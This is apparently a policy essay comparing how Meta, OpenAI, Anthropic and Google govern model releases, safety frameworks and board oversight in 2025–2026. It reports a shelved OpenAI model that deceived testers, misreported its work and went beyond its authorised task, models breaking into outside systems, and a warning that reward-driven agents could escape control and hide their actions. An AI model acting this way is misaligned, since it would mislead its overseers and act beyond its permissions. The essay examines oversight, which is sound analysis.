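A policy chief does well when a hostile bill fails or a government lifts a ban. Allen reports that Joel Kaplan, for example, protected Meta's personalised advertising from regulators around the world. The post is sometimes openly partisan. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections*, discussed the departure of Kaplan, a Republican, alongside the gains Democrats were expected to make. Party connections are no reason to choose a head of testing, but if the policy chief also supervises the people who review models, somebody with these incentives helps decide how much risk is acceptable.

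There are still decent reasons to combine the two jobs. People who regularly talk to regulators and parents' groups learn early what the public will not forgive, and they can raise it in product meetings while the design is still easy to change. Reviewers may also benefit from a powerful boss. A team of 90 inside a research lab may have to argue with the lab's own leaders, whereas the head of global affairs can take the argument to the chief executive.

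In April 2024, Google moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. Less than two and a half years later, in 2026, it was moving a responsibility team out of DeepMind. That team could lose the closeness to the models that Google had sought in 2024. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes staff concerns that the team would lose access and independence and become worse at detecting threats.

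That could happen without anyone ordering a cover-up. Suppose the reviewers find in October that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computers, and Congress will vote on an AI bill in November. Their boss is trying to persuade Congress that the industry has such risks under control. A detailed written report would be awkward if it leaked, so the boss asks for a short briefing now and the full report in December. Each request sounds reasonable, but the people deciding on the release get less information than they otherwise would.

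Putting reviewers under a chief legal officer can also make it harder for outsiders to see their findings. Companies can usually refuse to hand over confidential legal advice in a lawsuit. Test results do not become legal advice just because a lawyer runs the department, but a memo that mixes the two is harder for a court or regulator to obtain.

The main problem is that political risk and actual harm are different. A good policy chief can predict what will cause outrage. This helps with a chatbot that flirts with children, because almost anyone who sees the transcript will be outraged. It helps much less with a model that makes a biological attack slightly easier, since there may be no shocking transcript and no angry voters until the attack happens. Combining the jobs therefore seems more defensible for content rules than for severe risks, though even for content rules it depends on whether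 the chief executive listens to the policy chief.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

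The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and tell a child that their body was attractive, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or to write a false story about a living public figure if it stated that the story was untrue. According to the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal or even preferable, so the rules set a minimum standard, which three departments had reviewed and approved.

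Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters sent its questions, the company deleted the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and that enforcement had been uneven. Meta had not revised the passages on race and false stories when Reuters published its story.

Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the sign-offs. If the examples contradicted Meta's policies, either the review failed because the reviewers approved them without noticing, or someone got around it by adding them afterward. Meta has not said publicly which happened.

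Meta made more changes under outside pressure. At the end of August, it said it was training its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or potentially inappropriate romance, and it limited which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it announced controls that would let parents block the characters. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters altogether while it built a new version.

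That same month, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages disclosed in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. Some dated from early 2024, and they concerned companion chatbots in general, not the wording of the 200-page document. Child-safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots that minors could use. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs, had also thought the approach unwise and predicted a public backlash. According to the messages, Mark Zuckerberg wanted looser restrictions than staff proposed. Meta accused New Mexico of selecting documents to give a misleading picture.

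If the messages are representative, the policy chief did what the argument for combining the roles says he should. He saw the outrage coming more than a year before it arrived, and he told his colleagues. He just couldn't stop the product. Meanwhile, public policy staff, from the same side of the company, approved standards that permitted the behaviour he was worried about. (It is unclear whether they did so under Clegg or under Joel Kaplan, who replaced him in January 2025.)

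Reuters gave the chief ethicist's title but no name, and the approvals it described came from departments rather than individuals. This is a clear example of Bovens's problem of many hands. A lawyer could assume the ethicist had considered the effect on children, while the ethicist could assume the lawyers had checked whether the text was safe to adopt. It is also unclear whether the ethicist could have blocked the document or had only been asked for an opinion. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the story and asked Meta to identify the people responsible.

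Meta received bad publicity over the chatbot standards and changed its product, but it has not announced that anyone lost a job, a bonus or a responsibility over them, and no named person is known to have faced any other consequence. Kaplan's departure does not look like a punishment. Zuckerberg praised him warmly when it became public, and CNA's *Meta's global affairs officer Joel Kaplan to leave company after 15 years* discusses it in the context of the midterm elections and does not mention the standards.

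### OpenAI and the California safety bill

In August 2025 Lehane wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a bill that would make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI had already published such a framework. In the letter, he asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or had a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Anthropic endorsed the bill the following month.

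Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, was among those who compared OpenAI's lobbying with its safety claims. Lehane had said the company worked to improve SB 53, and Calvin answered in October that reading this had made him laugh out loud. He also said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages about the bill. He accused the company of using its lawsuit against Elon Musk to intimidate its critics.

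Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments on harmonising it with other rules. He said the subpoena was meant to find out whether Musk was behind Encode's involvement in the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's mission alignment team, publicly disagreed, writing that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

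Kwon's reply is partly convincing. The European code also requires a safety framework, so a company that followed it would be doing much of what California wanted. An agreement with a federal agency is a much weaker substitute, because it was voluntary and California could not enforce it. Under Lehane's proposal, OpenAI could have kept its safety framework while avoiding a state regulator that could fine it for breaking its own promises. The proposal was consistent with having a safety policy, but it would have made OpenAI less accountable for following it.

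A similar gap appeared in February 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out inspections and sets binding standards. Hours later Lehane confirmed that OpenAI wanted global rules, but according to Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*, he described a loose network of national institutes that test models and give advice. He said the network could eventually grow into something like international aviation regulation.

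Lehane's background makes people suspicious of such statements. He worked in the Clinton White House and later set up Fairshake, a political fund that helped defeat candidates the crypto industry disliked. For *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky interviewed 18 people, including a former OpenAI employee who remembered wondering why the company employed Lehane at all. An old colleague of Lehane's told her that he fights this hard only for causes he believes in. That may well be true, but a sincere advocate would have the same difficulty judging evidence that OpenAI should wait.

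## How a release decision moves through the company

Evidence that a company should delay a release usually comes first from testers, who work several levels below anyone able to hold back a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published some account of how that evidence reaches the people who decide. To compare these accounts, suppose all three companies have just trained the same model, and early tests suggest it is far better at breaking into computers than any model already on sale.

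### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical work, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High for hacking if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards such a model would need.

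The hacking model first goes through automated tests, where reaching a preset score suggests that it may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. OpenAI does not say which staff write the report. The Preparedness team was the obvious candidate before the summer of 2026, and the subject leads under Saachi Jain, the head of safety, most likely write it now.

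The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a study by outside experts. It considers the quality of the tests as well as the scores. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

If the model has reached High, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each with a safeguard, gives evidence on how well the safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest conditions, such as limiting the model to vetted customers. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. This is a reasonable way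 to avoid needless delays, but it also biases the group slightly towards release before it reviews the evidence.

The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can overrule the group or decide without it, since OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. If leadership dislikes a chair's repeated objections, that chair is likely to serve only a short time.

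The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recommends in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the group. The current rule has some merit, because the board can dismiss a chief executive who makes a reckless decision, while a committee of employees with a veto would be harder to hold responsible. But this defence works only if the directors learn of an override in time to act.

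The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them, but the framework does not require the company to hold a launch for the directors' review. OpenAI's earlier *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) stated that executives would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases and that the committee could delay a launch. A briefing gives the directors a chance to object, but they still have to notice the problem and step in.

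OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major launches, the company also publishes its reasons for going ahead. However, it does not specifically promise to disclose when leadership rejects the group's advice.

OpenAI's rules for urgent cases cover only severe risks that develop suddenly, when the company can ask the group to fast-track a report. The framework sets no minimum review time for the more common problem of a launch date that arrives before testing is finished. If Altman wants an answer by Thursday and the group asks for another month of testing, he can go ahead without the extra testing.

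OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the hacking thresholds to a real model, Astra, which was then in development. The company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It called this assessment preliminary and did not classify the model as Critical. It tightened security and paused only the work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. A firm finding of Critical would have triggered the promise to halt development.

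Later that month, OpenAI said it was preparing another version of the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes an emergency rule: if safety and research staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the company immediately halts the flagged process. By contrast, a launch can go ahead if the Safety Advisory Group runs out of time.

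The company added more checks in the autumn. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI wrote that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every launch within its scope. The looser wording may only reflect the larger number of small decisions, and a blog post is weak evidence of a change in policy. The next version of the framework should clarify whether the group must review these decisions.

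### Anthropic's risk reports

At Anthropic, the same model might not reach any of the policy's thresholds. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy removed references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had kept under assessment without making them a formal category. No entry up to May 2026 in the policy's change log records their return (Anthropic, 2026). The model's skills would still be relevant to "high-stakes sabotage", the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems could manipulate how the company trains or deploys later models, but that category fits less well when an outside criminal uses the model to rob a bank.

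Anthropic may still make decisions about hacking under other rules or through executives' judgement, outside the approval chain in the policy.

The main evidence in that chain is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and the internal models that add significant risk. OpenAI's staff prepare their files for a particular launch, whereas Anthropic's report covers overall risk. A file on one launch may omit risks that build up across several models, and a periodic report may be months old when the next model is ready. Anthropic revised its rules on updates for individual models in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May.

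According to Williams and Freund, employees with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted report and flag possible violations anonymously. This is useful because someone who spent one afternoon on a test can object if the report calls it thorough. At OpenAI, an employee can ask for a summary, which makes omissions harder to spot.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make their joint decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust mostly receive information at this stage. Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since April, requires Anthropic to brief the trust regularly and lets the trust ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could also require the board's approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. They think this would add little burden, and it would make the board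 share responsibility for the decision.

The board and the trust must already approve the report in one situation, when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors have already released something similar. OpenAI allows a version of this argument with a public announcement, but its framework does not require a vote by its directors. Anthropic's rule is better because this is one of the easiest arguments to make when a launch is late, and the company has to persuade two bodies that do not run the launch. However, the rule depends on someone inside the company first admitting that the case relies on marginal risk.

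Anthropic's records show a small example of time pressure. The first version of the policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round three days late because staff were improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. Even then, some of the tests lacked basic techniques. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay was minor, and the company deserves credit for disclosing it, but the extension shows that a company can change deadlines it sets for itself.

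A harder case came in February 2026, when Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for its stronger models.

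Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic's broader argument for the rewrite was that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Any threshold that a company judges for itself has this problem. The new version weakens that incentive, though largely because crossing a threshold now has fewer consequences.

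### Google's five steps and the Launch Review forum

Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at GovAI, describes a process with five steps:

1. Identify the risks.
2. Assess how large they would be without safeguards.
3. Put safeguards in place.
4. Assess the risk that remains.
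5. Decide whether that risk is acceptable.

For the hacking model, staff would first check whether it had gained enough ability to need a new assessment. They would compare it with the framework's Critical Capability Level for cyber attacks, the point at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. They use an earlier "alert threshold" to tell when a model is getting close to that level. Version 3.1 also added lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, but only for weapons of mass destruction and for a model's ability to understand its situation and act unnoticed. These lower thresholds would not apply to a model that was good at hacking but below the critical level.

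The fifth step is risk acceptance, which the published framework describes only vaguely. Its governance section assigns responsibilities "across the organization" and mentions escalation procedures. According to the GovAI analysis, the framework does not specify who is responsible for which decision, how escalation works, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Judging by the analysis, it also has no rule for what happens if the launch date arrives before the fourth step is finished.

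The fifth step most likely takes place in DeepMind's Launch Review forum, since a body that approves releases can presumably refuse one. But in the description it published in February, Google does not identify the forum's members, explain how they vote, or specify whether Demis Hassabis can overrule them. The membership matters because a forum of safety specialists would be very different from one of product managers waiting for the model.

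The forum's job is also limited, because Google reviews the applications built on a model separately, through central risk reviews and several other launch forums. This has practical advantages, since a browser assistant that can click on links and buy things raises different problems from the model underneath it. But if the Launch Review forum approves the hacking model assuming it will have no internet access, and a product team later adds that access, the safeguard depends on the application reviewers knowing about the forum's assumption.

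Google discloses more about the evidence behind its release decisions than about who makes them. For Gemini 3, it published a report on how it had tested the model against the critical levels and why it judged the model safe to deploy. The UK's AI Security Institute had early access, and independent evaluators such as Apollo Research contributed assessments. This gives outsiders enough information to dispute Google's reasoning, although the public record doesn't identify who accepted it.

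A large company may well have clear procedures that it does not publish, and Google's staff presumably know who runs the forum. That would be enough to manage launches, but it does little to help regulators or customers who want to know whom to question after a bad launch.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports for a launch | Risk Report every three to six months, with updates on single models | Risk assessments before and after safeguards |
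| Who decides | Chief executive or someone he designates, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum, members undisclosed |
| What the company records | Reports to the group, its decision and its reasoning | Overall risk and the reasons for going ahead | Test results and reasons for deployment, as with Gemini 3 |
| If people disagree | Leadership can overrule the group, and the board can reverse leadership | No published rule for a split between the two | Escalation procedures, details undisclosed |
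| If time is short | Fast track for sudden risks, no minimum time for review | Updates between regular reports | No rule described |

### Separate frameworks for regulators

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a second framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and the European Union's rules. Google appears to use a single document for both its own purposes and regulatory compliance.

OpenAI released its second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, but described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework covers much smaller harms. It includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands of deaths and grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework also adds harmful manipulation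 and loss of control to the risks covered.

Its most useful addition is a fuller written record of why OpenAI accepts a risk. The company must document why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might change that. For the hacking model, it might write that the risk is acceptable as long as only vetted security firms have access. If the sales team later wants to offer the model to everyone, anyone who reads the record can see that the company needs to decide again.

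OpenAI also states that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable, so this commitment is not necessarily stricter than the Preparedness Framework, although it sounds stricter.

The document assigns legal responsibility to companies rather than people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU, and its board oversees the risks there, so a European regulator has a particular board to question. The document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment.

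Changing the document involves more people than approving a model. The Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the general counsel and several others can propose an update. So can the head of preparedness, though OpenAI may since have dropped that post. The legal department runs the process. Major changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board, and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days.

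The top tier for hacking in OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework is almost word for word the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, but it omits the promise to halt development. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under California law, so its most demanding promise about a dangerous hacking model appears only in the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

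Anthropic's equivalent is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi cites it as proof that the company will make one submission for the law and another "for real" if it has to. The GovAI analysis is milder, but it also describes separating the two as unnecessary and is tentatively positive about Google's decision not to do the same.

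The companies can reasonably argue that if every ambitious goal became a legal obligation, their lawyers would advise them to set fewer goals, and that a voluntary document lets safety staff promise more. But a promise that isn't legally binding is easier to drop when keeping it becomes expensive. The companies could keep both documents, moving the few promises that can stop a launch or a training run into the legal text and leaving the research goals in the voluntary one.

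### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but does not name them.

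Explaining the decision to the press, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users about its work, and that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off. It is unclear from these accounts who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, it belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. If he designated Jain, then the head of safety has the power to stop a major release, but she may equally have been explaining someone else's decision.

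OpenAI's written procedure, the Preparedness Framework, covers deception only indirectly. Deception is not one of the three abilities it tracks, but a model at the High level for hacking needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably at least at High, since OpenAI had been unable to rule out the Critical level for Astra in August.

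Even then, a deceptive model does not automatically fail. OpenAI can argue that a model is safe on one or more grounds, such as that its values are sound and it shows very few signs of deception, that monitoring will catch harmful actions, or that it lacks the access to carry them out. Evidence of deception badly weakens the first argument. It also makes monitoring harder, and the framework requires safeguards to withstand any tendency testers find in the model to undermine them. But the company could still have concluded that tightly limiting the model's access was enough.

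The Frontier Governance Framework covers deception more directly, under loss of control, but most of its tiers for that risk are still exploratory. Under the published texts, OpenAI had to consider the deception but could decide either way, though it may have had a stricter internal rule. OpenAI says it has required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour since the attack on Hugging Face in July, but it has not published a passing score that outsiders could use to check this case.

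The decision is still good evidence that someone at OpenAI can stop a launch at an awkward time, in this case the day before the company's annual developer conference. That is a reason to trust its chain of approvals more than one that had never stopped anything. Free Press Journal says major developers rarely shelve a model on safety grounds.

How much more trust it deserves is harder to judge, because safety concerns and business interests favored the same decision. A coding assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face and an Australian health database that summer, so another incident could have been very expensive. A tougher test would be a model that customers love and that mainly endangers strangers, such as one that follows every instruction perfectly, including those of a competent criminal. Nobody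 in the sales department would want to delay its release, and the Safety Advisory Group might be the only body arguing for a delay.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, the model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Amodei also said the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

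Part of the announcement was already public. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market prospectus on 26 October. The company listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors.

The prospectus attributes the choice to the company, and Amodei announced it, but neither account identifies which body approved it. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the decision would naturally have fallen to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, since development decisions also need the officer's approval. They may have consulted the board or the trust, but the policy did not clearly require a vote on a delay. That is sensible, because requiring a vote could make it harder to delay a release than to proceed with one.

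The policy did not require the delay either. Anthropic had dropped its old commitment to pause, but it stated in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Amodei used that freedom. By the company's own standards, he could also have started pretraining in November, unless an unpublished security requirement prevented it.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because the company is the only source for both the original and new dates and alone decides when the work is good enough. The blogger still believes that some delay occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That inference is fair, but it means that investors, who could sue, had a firmer reason to believe the announcement than the public the delay was supposed to protect, which is odd for a safety policy.

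The same post notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including new models on 22 September and 9 November, although it held back the general release of some newer models until its misuse filters improved. The shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines. The blogger takes this as a sign that investors did not think the six-week delay would hurt the company, but acknowledges that the price is a poor guide because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

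Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of its lead over competitors. That kind of loss may not show up in one day's trading. The delay was longer and more damaging than a six-week wait, and the public explanation came months afterwards.

Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that a pause under the old commitment would have credibly signaled that the company considered the risks serious. A voluntary delay is a weaker signal because outsiders don't know whether the security team was missing a particular control or the executives simply felt uneasy. The reason for the delay also affects what should happen in January. If Anthropic had recorded the missing measure and the two people who must confirm it is in place, staff could object if pretraining began without it. With only a date, they can check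 that the company waited, but not that it finished the work.

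## Board committees and their power over releases

Anthropic's directors had the authority to overrule Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer if the two had decided to rush the company's next model instead of delaying it. But a full board usually meets only a few times a year, and it also has to deal with the accounts, executive pay and large deals. When a subject needs closer attention, the board can give it to a committee of a few directors who meet more often and read more of the evidence.

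Delaware law does not require a committee on AI safety, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each set one up. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta leave AI safety to committees with broader responsibilities, and Alphabet also has an advisory council. Only OpenAI's committee is publicly known to have the power to halt a release.

### What makes a committee effective

Audit committees are a useful model because Congress has written rules for them. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed American companies to fill their audit committees with independent directors. The committee hires and supervises the outside auditor, can pay its own lawyers and advisers with company money, and must give employees a confidential way to complain. Stock exchange rules also require the committee to have a written charter. The company must tell investors whether the committee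 includes a financial expert.

Most of this also applies to AI safety. A charter establishes, before any dispute over a launch date, what the committee may examine. Independence means that the chief executive does not vote on whether to stop the company's product. Directors with expertise can tell a thorough test from a hurried one. They also need a way to get information that executives do not volunteer and, because they work part-time, staff who can read full reports. The committee can only advise unless it has the authority to stop a release.

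A committee's power over releases probably depends most on the information it receives. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and later did, but it could not delay a product it had not heard about. A committee that had no veto but knew about the launch beforehand would have been better placed, because it could have taken its objection to the full board in time.

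### OpenAI's committee, from advice to a veto

OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, the same month Jan Leike resigned. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five senior employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. The committee therefore had six managers, including Altman, and three outside directors until Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. It could only make recommendations to the full board.

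This first version had little independence and no power to stop anything. But it had good access to information, because its members included the people in charge of the tests.

The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes, and the board then adopted its recommendation for independent oversight. In September 2024 Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on the committee, while Altman and the employees left it. The new committee, along with the full board, could delay a launch. OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on technical tests, reports on models after their release, and regular contact with the safety and security teams. The committee had already reviewed the safety results for o1, a model released that month.

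The committee has a written mandate, a board resolution dated 15 September 2024, but OpenAI has not published it.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, now called OpenAI Group, controlled by a non-profit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a non-profit exists to serve, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state. Both agreed not to object, on conditions that made the committee much harder to weaken.

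The most important condition, set out in the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, lets the committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The Delaware conditions extend this power to cases "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

The committee can therefore stop a model that has passed all of OpenAI's own tests. For example, it could hold back a chatbot that made users' delusions worse, even if the chatbot were harmless in every category that the Preparedness Framework tracks. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee's job covers the effect of AI on people's mental health as well as bioweapons and cyber attacks.

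Under the California memorandum, the committee is also to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, to be set out in a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. Depending on the contract's terms, a launch might have to wait for the committee's consent, or it might go ahead unless the committee objects in time. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision.

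The chair, Kolter, must be a director of the Foundation and "will not be a director on the PBC Board" (the board of OpenAI Group). He has "full observation rights" at all meetings of that board and its committees. He also receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety. This lets him follow the company's business without owing a duty to its shareholders. But if executives leave a bad test result out of the directors' papers, he would have to hear about it from the safety staff.

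Another condition requires OpenAI Group's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The rule also covers everything the committee's members do in that role. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must balance the company's public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The difference may be smaller in practice, because an OpenAI director who wants an early launch can argue that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals.

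As Kolter told O'Brien, the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, but until then the board could presumably have taken those powers back with another resolution. OpenAI cannot end the California memorandum without the state's consent, and a San Francisco court settles any disputes. The Foundation must also notify the attorney general before it makes a material change to the committee's authority. None of the voluntary safety frameworks has comparable protection.

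### Overlapping boards and missing staff

OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that every Foundation director at the time of the restructuring, apart from Kolter, would also sit on OpenAI Group's board, partly to avoid "fragmented governance". The other three committee members at the time were therefore also directors of OpenAI Group. In that role they might approve a data centre because of the revenue it should bring in, but on the committee they would have to ignore that revenue when deciding whether to release the model meant to run there.

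The overlap has some merit, since directors who know the business can ask better questions. To address the conflict, the agreements require annual training on the two sets of duties. OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

The agreements also gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed two new directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but put both on the company's board as well. According to Not For Private Gain, Nubank and BNY are significant OpenAI customers.

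Staffing may be a more serious problem. When the agreements came out, Nathan Calvin of Encode told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain, whose report Calvin co-signed, found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff helping to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation could have a small oversight staff that it hasn't announced, but Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in court that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

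The Foundation could fix this fairly easily. Under the California memorandum, the company must supply the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee has no staff, the Foundation either has not asked for any or has not insisted.

Suppose the committee receives an 80-page Safeguards Report on Thursday for a launch on Tuesday. Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo runs a company, so they may have little time to examine it. Two full-time analysts could spend the weekend checking whether the testers used new prompts to test a retrained filter, and give the directors a list of questions by Monday.

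### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The OpenAI Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board, the same role Kolter has. This appears to satisfy the condition about a second director several weeks before the deadline.

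Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, explained that he joined because he saw a meaningful risk of people losing control of AI, catastrophically and irreversibly, in the very near term. His subjective estimates of that risk were 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He argued that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, which could speed up progress sharply. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to escape human control and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical.

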